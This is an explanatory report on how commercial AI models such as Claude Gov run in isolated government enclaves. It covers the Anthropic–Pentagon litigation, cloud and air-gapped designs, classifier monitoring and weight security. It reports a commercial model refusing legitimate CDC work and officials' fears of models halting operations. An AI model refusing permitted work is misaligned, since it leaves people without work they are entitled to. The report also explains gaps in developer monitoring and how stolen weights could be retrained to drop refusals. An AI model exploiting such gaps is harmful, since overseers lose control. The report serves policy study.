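# Isolated government deployments of commercial AI models and the developer's safeguards

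## What an isolated government deployment is and who takes part in it

An isolated or segregated government deployment is a copy of a commercial AI model that runs for a government customer on infrastructure separate from the developer's public service. Agencies set up these copies so that their staff can use models like Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini on material that must stay on government networks. The separation protects the agency's data, but it also removes most of the means an AI company ordinarily uses to notice and stop misuse, because the developer is no longer present where people use its model.

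Most public knowledge of these deployments comes from the United States, much of it from one dispute. In March 2026 Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which official documents have called the Department of War since September 2025) over its decision to exclude the company as a supplier. The fullest account of how Claude runs on military systems is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. On the technical points she relied largely on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

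### What sets it apart from other ways of buying a model

Organisations usually get access to a commercial AI model through an enterprise account. The customer sends requests over the internet to machines run by the developer or a cloud company, and gets much the same model and safeguards as other business customers. Government bodies buy these accounts too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government until the agency could use the model for its work.

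A customer can add a data-residency promise to such an account, under which the developer or cloud company agrees to store the customer's data, and sometimes to process it, in a particular country or region. This matters for privacy law and for which country's courts can demand the data, but the supplier still controls the model.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. A government can then run it on its own machines without the developer's help or knowledge, subject at most to a licence. In a segregated deployment, the developer keeps its model proprietary, as it would with an enterprise account, but someone else runs the copy, as with an open-weight model.

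### How a copy runs without its developer

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Inference means using these weights to compute an answer to a request. It requires the file, some software and suitable chips. Anyone who has these can run the model inside a closed building, without any involvement from the company that trained it.

Inference also does not change the weights, so a delivered model does not learn from its users or drift over time. The district court accepted that deployed Claude models are static in this sense. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it entirely, because it cannot patch the old one as a software company patches a program.

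An enclave is the closed government environment in which the model runs. Some enclaves have an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside, so data enter and leave only by controlled transfer. Others keep a few guarded connections. The host is the organization that operates the machines, which may be a cloud company, a contractor or the agency itself.

American officials grade these environments by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using two overlapping schemes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services for federal agencies in general. The Pentagon has its own grades for cloud systems, called Impact Levels, which fall under the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

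- FedRAMP High: the strictest FedRAMP grade, for unclassified data whose loss or corruption could do severe harm.
- Impact Level 4 (IL4): controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy keeps from general release.
- Impact Level 5 (IL5): the most sensitive unclassified data, including data in unclassified national security systems.
- Impact Level 6 (IL6): classified information up to the level of secret.
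- Top Secret: information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Officials also speak of "IL7", which Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), called a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

A grade determines what data an agency may put into a system. Whether the developer can observe or change anything inside the enclave depends on how the host has built it and what the parties have agreed.

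### The parties and their contracts

Up to five parties take part in a deployment. The developer trains the model and the host runs it. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government, often builds the model into a larger product. The agency buys that product, and a user, such as an intelligence analyst, types the requests. One company can fill several roles. For example, Google makes Gemini and also operates a cloud.

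The developer's contract may be with another company rather than with the government. The Pentagon used Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and it was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, referred in an internal memorandum to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The best-known such contractor is Palantir, whose military data-analysis platform, Maven Smart System, had Claude built in.

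In a chain like this, the agency has a contract with the prime contractor, and the prime contractor has one with the developer. The host may have a contract with any of the three. The analyst usually has no contract with the developer and answers to the agency. A prohibition in the developer's usage policy therefore applies to the analyst only if the contractor and the agency pass it down. If someone breaks it, the developer's first claim for breach of contract is against the contractor.

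Agencies also deal with developers directly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, reached an agreement with Anthropic in August 2025 to supply Anthropic's government models to all three branches. The Pentagon has signed its own agreements with developers and cloud companies.

### Four powers over a public service

A developer has four powers over how people use its model on its public service. It can monitor requests, because they pass through systems that it can log and scan. It can intervene, for instance by blocking an answer. It can change the model or the safeguards around it at any time. It can also end a customer's access.

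| Arrangement | See use | Intervene | Change the model | Cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise account, with or without data residency | Yes, within the privacy terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Segregated deployment, as with Anthropic's government models | No | No | Only by supplying a new one | No; it can withhold later models |
| Open-weight model that the government runs alone | No | No | No; the government can retrain it | No |

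The middle row is based on the court record about Claude Gov, the models Anthropic built for national security customers. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy still applies, but the district court described it as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

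The copy does keep its training, so if Anthropic has trained a model to decline certain requests, it will still decline them inside the enclave without anyone at the company being involved. In effect, the developer has intervened in advance, and it can set a different threshold for refusal for a government customer. Anthropic advertised in its announcement of Claude Gov that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

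Courts have differed over Anthropic's power to change the model. Anthropic only hands a model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a copy already in place. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, nonetheless found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The technical facts are consistent with both views, because a developer that cannot control the running copy still decides what goes into the next one.

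Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). It could stop supplying new models or let a contract lapse, but the copy in the enclave would keep working until the host removed it. All these findings concern one company's product, and other developers may have negotiated more or less access.

### How the market arose

Anthropic says it has supported the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer (a maker of the most capable models) to deploy on the government's classified networks. At first, it offered two of its smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, through Amazon Web Services, in a marketplace for the intelligence agencies and in Amazon's cloud region for government work. It also added exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use the models for foreign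 intelligence analysis.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June, and a person familiar with them told Nextgov/FCW that they could operate in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Also in June, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorised Claude for work at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5.

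Larger contracts followed in 2025, when the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Anthropic's agreement, from July, was for two years. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made Anthropic's award, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, with no change to its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

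In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors for unclassified work. Google's Gemini came first, and Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were to follow soon after (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but the plan for Claude was dropped when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. In late February and early March 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars it from certain defence systems.

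On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks at IL6 and IL7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. By then SpaceX included xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren noted in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

Among the eight companies, Michael distinguished open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reflection, a start-up, makes open models, so the developer's four powers differ a good deal across the arrangements. The announcement was partly a statement of intent. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the department gave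 no prices and did not say when the models would be available.

### What is deployed now

The unclassified portal GenAI.mil has offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini since 31 August 2026, all three at IL5. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT arrived after months of security testing. In its May announcement, the Pentagon counted over 1.3 million users of the portal. By July the count was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

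It is harder to tell how much those people do with it. The department claimed in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official with access to the portal, who said in September that they could not build agents on it and had done four hours' worth of office work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The department and the official may mean different things by "agent", but a count of users or agents is weak evidence of what a deployment can do.

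Almost all the information about the classified networks comes from the Pentagon, which has an interest in showing that it can manage without Anthropic. In June it said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, despite the government's ban.

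The legal position is also unsettled. The district court struck down one supply chain designation in August, the D.C. Circuit upheld another in September, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still open on 18 November, when Foretek (2026) reported on it in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which is a repost and so a weak source for his exact words. If the quotation is accurate, he did not say that every copy was gone.

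## Choosing how isolated the deployment is and who runs the machines

An agency that wants a commercial model on its own systems has to decide how far to cut the model off from other networks and who will operate the machines. These decisions are separate, since a cloud company can run a model that customers reach over the internet and still keep the developer from reading anything, and a developer's own staff can work inside a data centre with no outside connection. Most public evidence comes from the cloud companies' documentation and announcements, which are a better guide to how a service should work than to how a particular agency has set it up.

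### Four designs

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one unit. In a government region, only public bodies and their contractors can be customers. Microsoft's Azure Government, for example, offers OpenAI's models in regions in Arizona and Virginia. Microsoft can process a request in whichever of the two is more available, but stored data stay in the region the agency picked. In September 2026, Microsoft added three GPT-5.6 models and a service for building agents (*Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026).

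In this design, the cloud company holds the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models through its Bedrock service. When a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's software in an account that the Bedrock team owns, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The team has one such account for each developer in each region, and the developer cannot access it.

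A classified region works similarly, but it sits on networks for secret or top secret work and its users need clearances. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic said only people who work in classified environments could use Claude Gov. Microsoft runs separate Secret and Top Secret clouds. According to Microsoft (2025), agencies can also run open-source models or build their own in the Top Secret cloud, which gives them an alternative if a developer withdraws.

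The developer's powers vary most in classified regions, because they depend on what the parties agree. Anthropic delivers Claude Gov and cannot see, alter or stop it afterwards. OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would run the safety stack for its classified deployment itself, update its classifiers and keep cleared staff involved. OpenAI wrote this the day after it reached the agreement, so the document is evidence of what the company expected to do, not of how the system has worked since.

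The third option is to put the machines on the customer's own premises behind an air gap. Google sells a system for this, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which it built to run permanently without a connection to the internet or Google's public cloud. Google first surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, then a hardware company ships the racks, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. The smallest installation has three racks plus one for operations. Staff download software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and verify its checksum, a short code computed from the file, to make sure nothing changed on the way.

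In Singapore, early adopters of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud included the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (a defence ministry agency), GovTech Singapore, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, according to SC Media. The product comes in isolated and connected versions, and SC Media did not report which version each agency chose.

Finally, an agency can run a model on a device in the field, known as the edge. Google makes an air-gapped appliance for this that runs AI services on the device itself. Google Cloud claims in a brief that it has demonstrated "tactical AI inference" in live defence exercises. The services it documents for the appliance are pre-trained ones that other programs call, and they are not evidence that a large Gemini model runs there.

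| Design | Who holds the weights | Who can log in | Where prompts and logs are | How data cross the boundary | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government region | Cloud company | Agency users; cloud staff who maintain the service | In the cloud company's region, if anyone stores them | Encrypted network connections | Supply new models and set conditions that the cloud company enforces |
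| Classified region | Cloud company | Cleared users and operators | In the classified cloud | Guarded transfers between networks | Anthropic: supply new models. OpenAI, by its own account: also monitor, block and update |
| Air-gapped installation | Whoever operates the site | The agency's users and the operator's staff | On the premises | Portable drives | Supply new models, unless the developer is also the operator |
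| Field device | The unit that has the device | The unit's users and administrators | On the device until someone moves them | Portable drives or an occasional link | Supply new models |

### One request through a government region

Suppose an analyst asks Claude to summarise a report through Bedrock in Amazon's US government region. AWS's documentation describes Bedrock in general and notes that details vary by region, but the request's basic path is as follows.

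1. The analyst's application encrypts the request and sends it to Bedrock, where AWS checks that the account has permission to use the model. Anthropic cannot see this.
2. AWS compares the agency's data-retention setting with the minimum that the model requires. If the agency forbids storage and the model needs it, Bedrock rejects the request. Anthropic cannot see the request, although it may have set the condition.
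3. Claude computes an answer inside the account that AWS owns. Anthropic has no access to the account, its logs, the prompt or the answer.
4. AWS may scan the exchange for abuse. What it keeps depends on the model, and Anthropic does not receive it.
5. The answer returns to the analyst, and the agency can record the activity in its own logs. Anthropic could see these only if the agency showed them to it.
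6. If AWS suspects a violation of its terms or Anthropic's, it can ask the agency for an explanation and suspend its access. Anthropic would find out only if someone told it.

Anthropic therefore sees nothing at any step, but it still has some influence through AWS. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a policy of "zero operator access", under which AWS staff do not ordinarily see customers' content, and lists exceptions for particular models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags. AWS does this because Anthropic made human review a condition of access to those models. It keeps no requests to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

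These terms can change quickly. In June 2026 AWS described a setting that let Bedrock share customers' data with developers, and some models required it. AWS's *Data retention* shows that by October the company had stopped supporting this sharing and did the review itself. A developer that wants oversight of a government region therefore depends on what the host is willing to do.

Azure Government leaves more of the monitoring to the agency. On its commercial cloud, Microsoft analyses prompts for patterns of misuse, and its staff may take part in the analysis. As of July 2025, Microsoft had switched on only some of this monitoring for government customers and made them responsible for detecting misuse. Its content filters stayed on by default, though a customer could apply to change them. None of the OpenAI features it had enabled in Azure Government stored customer data. If a harmful request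 got past the filters, there might be nobody outside the agency who could notice it.

### The same request behind an air gap

Now suppose that the analyst works in a ministry with its own air-gapped Google installation, and puts the question to Gemini.

1. The analyst signs in with an account that the ministry's administrators manage, and the request travels over the ministry's internal network. Google cannot see it from outside.
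2. A gateway chooses a model and a processor, and records the call. Google announced this component in April 2026 and promised logging for "every inference call", according to Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. The record stays in the installation, so Google cannot see it from outside either.
3. Gemini computes the answer on the racks in the building. Google has no connection through which to watch or interrupt it.
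4. The answer goes back to the analyst, and the logs remain for the people who run the installation. Google could see them only if its own staff were among those people.

Whether Google's staff are present depends on how the customer divides the work. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes three groups. Infrastructure operators install and repair the system, apply security patches and watch for alerts. Platform administrators control accounts and permissions and can view logs. Application operators build and maintain the programs people use. An agency could fill all three groups itself or hire a contractor. A Google white paper also refers to installations that Google operates, with continuous monitoring and audit logs.

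In that last case, the developer has people inside the air gap, but they are there to keep the system secure, and secrecy rules would presumably limit what they could tell colleagues outside. It is also unclear how much they would learn from the gateway's logs, because Google did not specify in its announcement whether the logs contain the text of each prompt or only the time, user and model.

The air gap also makes the arrangement harder to change later. AWS could resume sharing data with developers by changing its service and terms. On an air-gapped system, someone with permission would have to copy the records onto a drive and carry them out.

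### How officials authorise a system

An official has to authorise any of these systems before an agency can put sensitive data into it. In the United States, the cloud company first documents how its service meets a long list of security requirements for encryption, access, the response to break-ins and similar matters. Assessors then test whether the service meets them. An official reads the results and, if the remaining risk is acceptable, signs the authorisation.

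Which organisation the approving official works for depends on the data. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) describes the approvals for its service offering OpenAI's models. The service gained FedRAMP High approval in September 2024, and the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approved it at IL4 and IL5. In early 2025 it was cleared for the Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which governs how intelligence agencies accept security risks in their computer systems. DISA added IL6, for secret data, that February.

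The Pentagon's approvals are provisional, meaning each part of the department can rely on the shared assessment but still has to authorise the system it builds on top. Air-gapped systems also need approval. Google Cloud announced in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that its air-gapped cloud had been authorised to host Top Secret and Secret missions, and later announced that its field appliance had reached IL6.

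These officials examine the security of the data. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, reviewed in April 2026, lists everything that the company's IL6 authorisation covers. Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash appear alongside firewalls, load balancers, backups and billing reports, but the list does not include what any of these components are used for. An analyst summarising foreign news and an official running an unlawful surveillance programme could use the same authorised system, and it would protect their data equally well.

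A security authorisation does not settle whether the government's intended uses or the developer's limits are acceptable, as Anthropic's history with the Pentagon shows. In addition to obtaining cloud authorisations for Claude, Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting and received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified work. Throughout this time, its terms contained the two prohibitions that the parties later disputed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not regarded them as a security risk.

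### Secrecy, resilience and dependence

One reason to isolate a deployment is that prompts can reveal which people, places and weapons an agency is interested in, and few of the developer's employees are cleared to know this. But a developer that cannot read prompts cannot notice misuse or learn that its model keeps making the same dangerous mistake. One compromise is to involve developer staff who have security clearances. OpenAI plans to do this with engineers who help the government and with safety researchers, although they could warn the public about a problem only as far as secrecy law allows.

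An isolated local copy also keeps working when the internet connection fails or when its developer objects to what the customer is doing. In his memorandum, Emil Michael worried that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The company cannot do either to a local copy already in place.

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to what Michael feared. If OpenAI runs and updates classifiers on a live military system, it can change what that system will answer. The Pentagon accepted the agreement anyway, so it seems not to regard a developer's continuing access as disqualifying in itself. Any government has to choose whether to allow such a connection, which lets the developer stop misuse but also interrupt legitimate work.

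An agency with a local copy still depends on the developer for better models, which tend to arrive later in more isolated systems. Directions on Microsoft (2024), in a roadmap updated in August 2026, listed GPT-5.2 in Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The GPT-5.6 models reached Azure Government a month later, and Microsoft's announcement did not name the classified clouds.

The model an agency already uses is also hard to replace. In February 2026, people familiar with the dispute expected that the military would need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). That estimate was optimistic if the goal was to replace Claude everywhere, since by the Pentagon's count about a tenth of classified work had still not moved in September. Staff have to remove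 each integration with other software, according to Scientific American. Owning the machines would not have spared them this work, but running a second supplier's model alongside the first might have. The agency would then have had to pay for and test both models.

### Protecting the weights

Each new site is another place where someone could steal the weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's classifiers or usage policy, and could retrain it to stop refusing requests. The number of sites grows quickly when cloud companies keep copies in several regions and customers install more on their premises. Smaller cloud providers add more sites. Cirrascale, for example, advertises Gemini in both connected and fully air-gapped environments.

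An air gap blocks the easiest route for a remote attacker. It protects less against an insider, who can reach the machines and may know how staff move files in and out. The checksum on incoming software shows only that a file arrived unaltered and cannot prevent anyone from copying it. The developer also has to trust guards and administrators who work for someone else.

Confidential computing is a partial answer. It keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only inside protected parts of the processor, so that even an administrator of the machine cannot read it. Usually, whoever holds the key also verifies which software the processor is running before releasing the key to it. A developer can therefore send encrypted weights to someone else's machine and release the key only to software it trusts.

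Google does something like this in the connected version of its product. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines on hardware that the customer buys and Google certifies, while Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, claims this protects both the customer's prompts and the developer's weights. If that is right, the developer and the customer need to trust each other less.

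This is a supplier's claim, though, and it is hard to uphold at an isolated site. Confidential computing is weakest against people who have plenty of time alone with the hardware, as the operators of an on-premises installation do. Behind an air gap, a system inside the enclave also has to verify the processor, so the developer cannot remotely withhold the key when something looks wrong. Directions on Microsoft reports that confidential virtual machines are available in all of Azure's government clouds, but this does not establish that Microsoft uses them to protect OpenAI's weights.

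### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI chose how to deploy its models partly to restrict what the Pentagon could do with them. It agreed to provide them for classified work only through the cloud and said that it would not deploy them on edge devices. In its view, this prevents the Pentagon from using them to power fully autonomous weapons, because that "would require edge deployment".

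An enemy can jam a weapon's radio link, or the weapon can travel out of range, so a weapon that has to find and attack targets by itself needs its software on board. A missile correcting its course also cannot wait for a large model in a distant data centre to reply. If OpenAI's models never leave the data centre, they cannot be the on-board software.

This works for weapons that carry their whole decision-making system with them, but the Pentagon's definition is broader. Under Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract cites, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on where the software runs. For example, a drone could circle an area and send pictures to a data centre, where a model picks a target and returns the coordinates. Simple guidance software on the drone then flies it there.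 If no person approves the attack, the drone and the model together meet the definition.

Such a link is ordinary military equipment, and pilots already fly armed drones by satellite from other continents. Jamming the link would defeat a drone that relied on a cloud model, but the drone could still be useful against an enemy that couldn't jam it. A delay of several seconds matters little when the drone can circle for an hour. A cloud model could also write a weapon's targeting software, or label the images used to train that software, without running on the weapon.

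The model's location matters less than whether it is connected to a weapon and whether a person has to approve what passes through that connection. An expert told Scientific American that Claude, as deployed on classified networks, had no connection to "effectors", the military term for things like weapons that act on the world, and so could not launch anything. This was a result of how the Pentagon had integrated Claude, and new software could change it. Cloud companies now sell services that let models operate other programs, and technically a weapon's control system is another program.

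Besides cloud deployment, OpenAI points to its safety stack, its staff, existing law and the contract as safeguards. The contract forbids using its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control. That clause would have little purpose if the architecture already made such use impossible.

Cloud deployment does give OpenAI a chance to notice and stop a stream of targeting requests, provided the requests pass through classifiers that OpenAI runs. It could not do this on a disconnected drone. How well such monitoring would work is disputed. In an internal memorandum published by The Information, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor whose own negotiations had just collapsed, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified system to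 settle the dispute.

Even if OpenAI's safeguards work as the company describes, they cover only its own models. The Pentagon can buy Google field devices that are already authorised for secret data, or run an open-weight model on hardware of its choice.

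## Deciding which model and which safeguards go inside

After choosing where a model will run, an agency has to agree with the developer on what to install there. The delivery includes the model's weights, any programs that check requests and answers, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Mistakes are slow to correct in an isolated deployment because the developer may never hear of them and may have to supply a new model to fix them.

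### The options

An agency can take the commercial model unchanged. Its developer trained it to refuse certain requests because anyone, including a criminal, might use a public service. An intelligence analyst may have good reasons to make some of the same requests, so the developer can instead offer a version fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to answer them. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more.

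Either version can run with classifiers around it. A blocking classifier scores each request or answer and stops any above a threshold. A recording classifier only stores the score, so it prevents harm only if someone reads the records and acts on them. Without a classifier, the model's training is the only technical barrier between a request and an answer.

Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the classifier will make mistakes. Suppose an agency sends 100,000 requests a day, ten of them forbidden, and a classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag nine forbidden requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. When misuse is this rare, even a fairly accurate classifier mostly flags legitimate work. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more forbidden requests through. An agency can avoid interrupting legitimate work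 by recording flagged requests without blocking them, but then the classifier won't stop the forbidden ones either.

### When safeguards stop legitimate work

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not describe the prompts, but they were likely about dangerous pathogens. Public health staff ask about pathogens, and developers make commercial models cautious about such questions because the answers could help someone build a biological weapon.

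Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to show that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company resolved the matter. The refusals occurred because a specialised agency was using a model built for the general public.

The CDC's problem was fairly easy to fix because Anthropic learned of it and could work with the agency and its partners. On a classified network, an analyst whose request fails may not be allowed to show the prompt to anyone at the company. If the refusal comes from the model's training, nobody on the network can switch it off, so the analyst can try rewording the request or wait for a different model.

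Military officials worry about refusals during operations. Emil Michael told a technology conference in March 2026 that he had reviewed contracts under which a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time of his review.

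Claude Gov cannot do this, because no program checks whether an operator has broken its terms. The model could, because of its training, decline a particular request and then answer the next one. Such a refusal could still matter a great deal in an operation, but an agency can look for refusals in advance by testing the model on the work it expects to do.

### What Claude Gov keeps of Claude's safeguards

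The district court listed three layers of protection around commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The company runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy that excludes applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

Claude Gov has been through Anthropic's training, but Anthropic adjusted the resulting model for government work. Instead of the real-time safeguards, it has only a monitor that records risk scores and cannot block anything. The usage policy still applies in a looser form. By January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

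An earlier blog post by thezvi, *A Tale of Three Contracts*, described more safeguards on Claude Gov than the court did. It said that external classifiers could refuse requests outright, and that Anthropic engineers helped with deployment and could monitor queries. The court's version is better supported, because the government could check Anthropic's evidence and did not rebut it. However, Anthropic stood to benefit from this evidence, since the less it could do to a running model, the weaker the government's claim that it might sabotage one.

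It is less clear what Anthropic changed in the training. Anthropic advertised fewer refusals on classified information, which may be a modest change. A document marked "secret" has probably leaked if it appears on a public service, so a developer may want its model to decline to work on it there, but users of a classified enclave are there to read such documents.

Relaxing refusals about tasks is a bigger step. Permission in the terms for offensive cyber operations has little practical effect if the model refuses to write code that breaks into computers, so Anthropic may have relaxed some of these refusals as well. Its announcement mentions a better understanding of cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis, which is different from writing such code, and does not list the requests that Claude Gov will accept and commercial Claude will not.

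Training a model to refuse less in one field could also weaken its refusals in others, because all its answers come from the same weights and fine-tuning can change many answers at once. For example, a model fine-tuned to discuss captured weapons manuals might also become more willing to explain how to make explosives. The developer can check for this by giving the model the same forbidden requests before and after fine-tuning, including requests on subjects where it did not mean to loosen refusals.

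Anthropic said that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it published no results with the announcement. Claude Gov could have scored differently on the same tests, and because it was designed to refuse less, a buyer would most want to see those differences.

Cloud providers and the Pentagon test new Claude models without Anthropic's supervision. They give each model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. This should show whether the model refuses things it ought to do. It is less likely to show how the model handles requests that nobody is supposed to make, unless the testers include some.

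### When the contract is the main barrier

Suppose an analyst asks a model to build profiles of thousands of Americans from location data the government bought from a broker. The commercial version of Claude might refuse. If it didn't, a real-time safeguard might intervene, and Anthropic could end the customer's access.

Claude Gov might refuse too, if its training still covers this kind of request. If it answered, the monitor would record a score that Anthropic would never see. The usage policy forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but only the agency, the contractor or the host could notice a breach, and each might have reasons not to report it. This failure is the opposite of the one in the CDC case. Once the model accepts a request, no technical safeguard blocks it, and the developer relies on a promise it cannot check.

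A permitted request can also go wrong. According to the district court, Anthropic told the Pentagon that using Claude for domestic surveillance could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". In that case the user has asked for nothing forbidden, so a classifier that looks for forbidden requests would have nothing to detect. The risk is greater when the model works as an agent, because it can run one search after another without anyone directing it.

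### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon as a better answer to this problem. It wrote that other AI companies, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. In Anthropic's case, the court's later findings support much of the claim, since Claude Gov has no safeguard that can block a request, but not all of it, because Claude Gov went through safety training like any other Claude model.

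OpenAI promised not to give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It said it had stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards were not ready, and that it would not remove important safeguards to improve its models' performance on national security tasks.

OpenAI planned to run classifiers that check Pentagon users' prompts and refuse any that might cross its red lines, according to Fortune (2026). These red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company might also fine-tune its models so that they would not easily comply with instructions that cross the lines. Claude Gov was fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

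Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model perform a task it had refused, Fortune (2026) reported. He also said OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where.

This arrangement is in tension with Pentagon policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", in a memorandum quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. OpenAI's safeguards may satisfy this wording, because a classifier is not a usage policy. But for an officer whose lawful request is refused, the effect is much the same whether a contract or a classifier blocked it.

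Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI announced it. A few days later, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The parties had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

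| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusals suited to the general public | Safety training, with fewer refusals on classified material | Safety training, perhaps with extra fine-tuning for the red lines |
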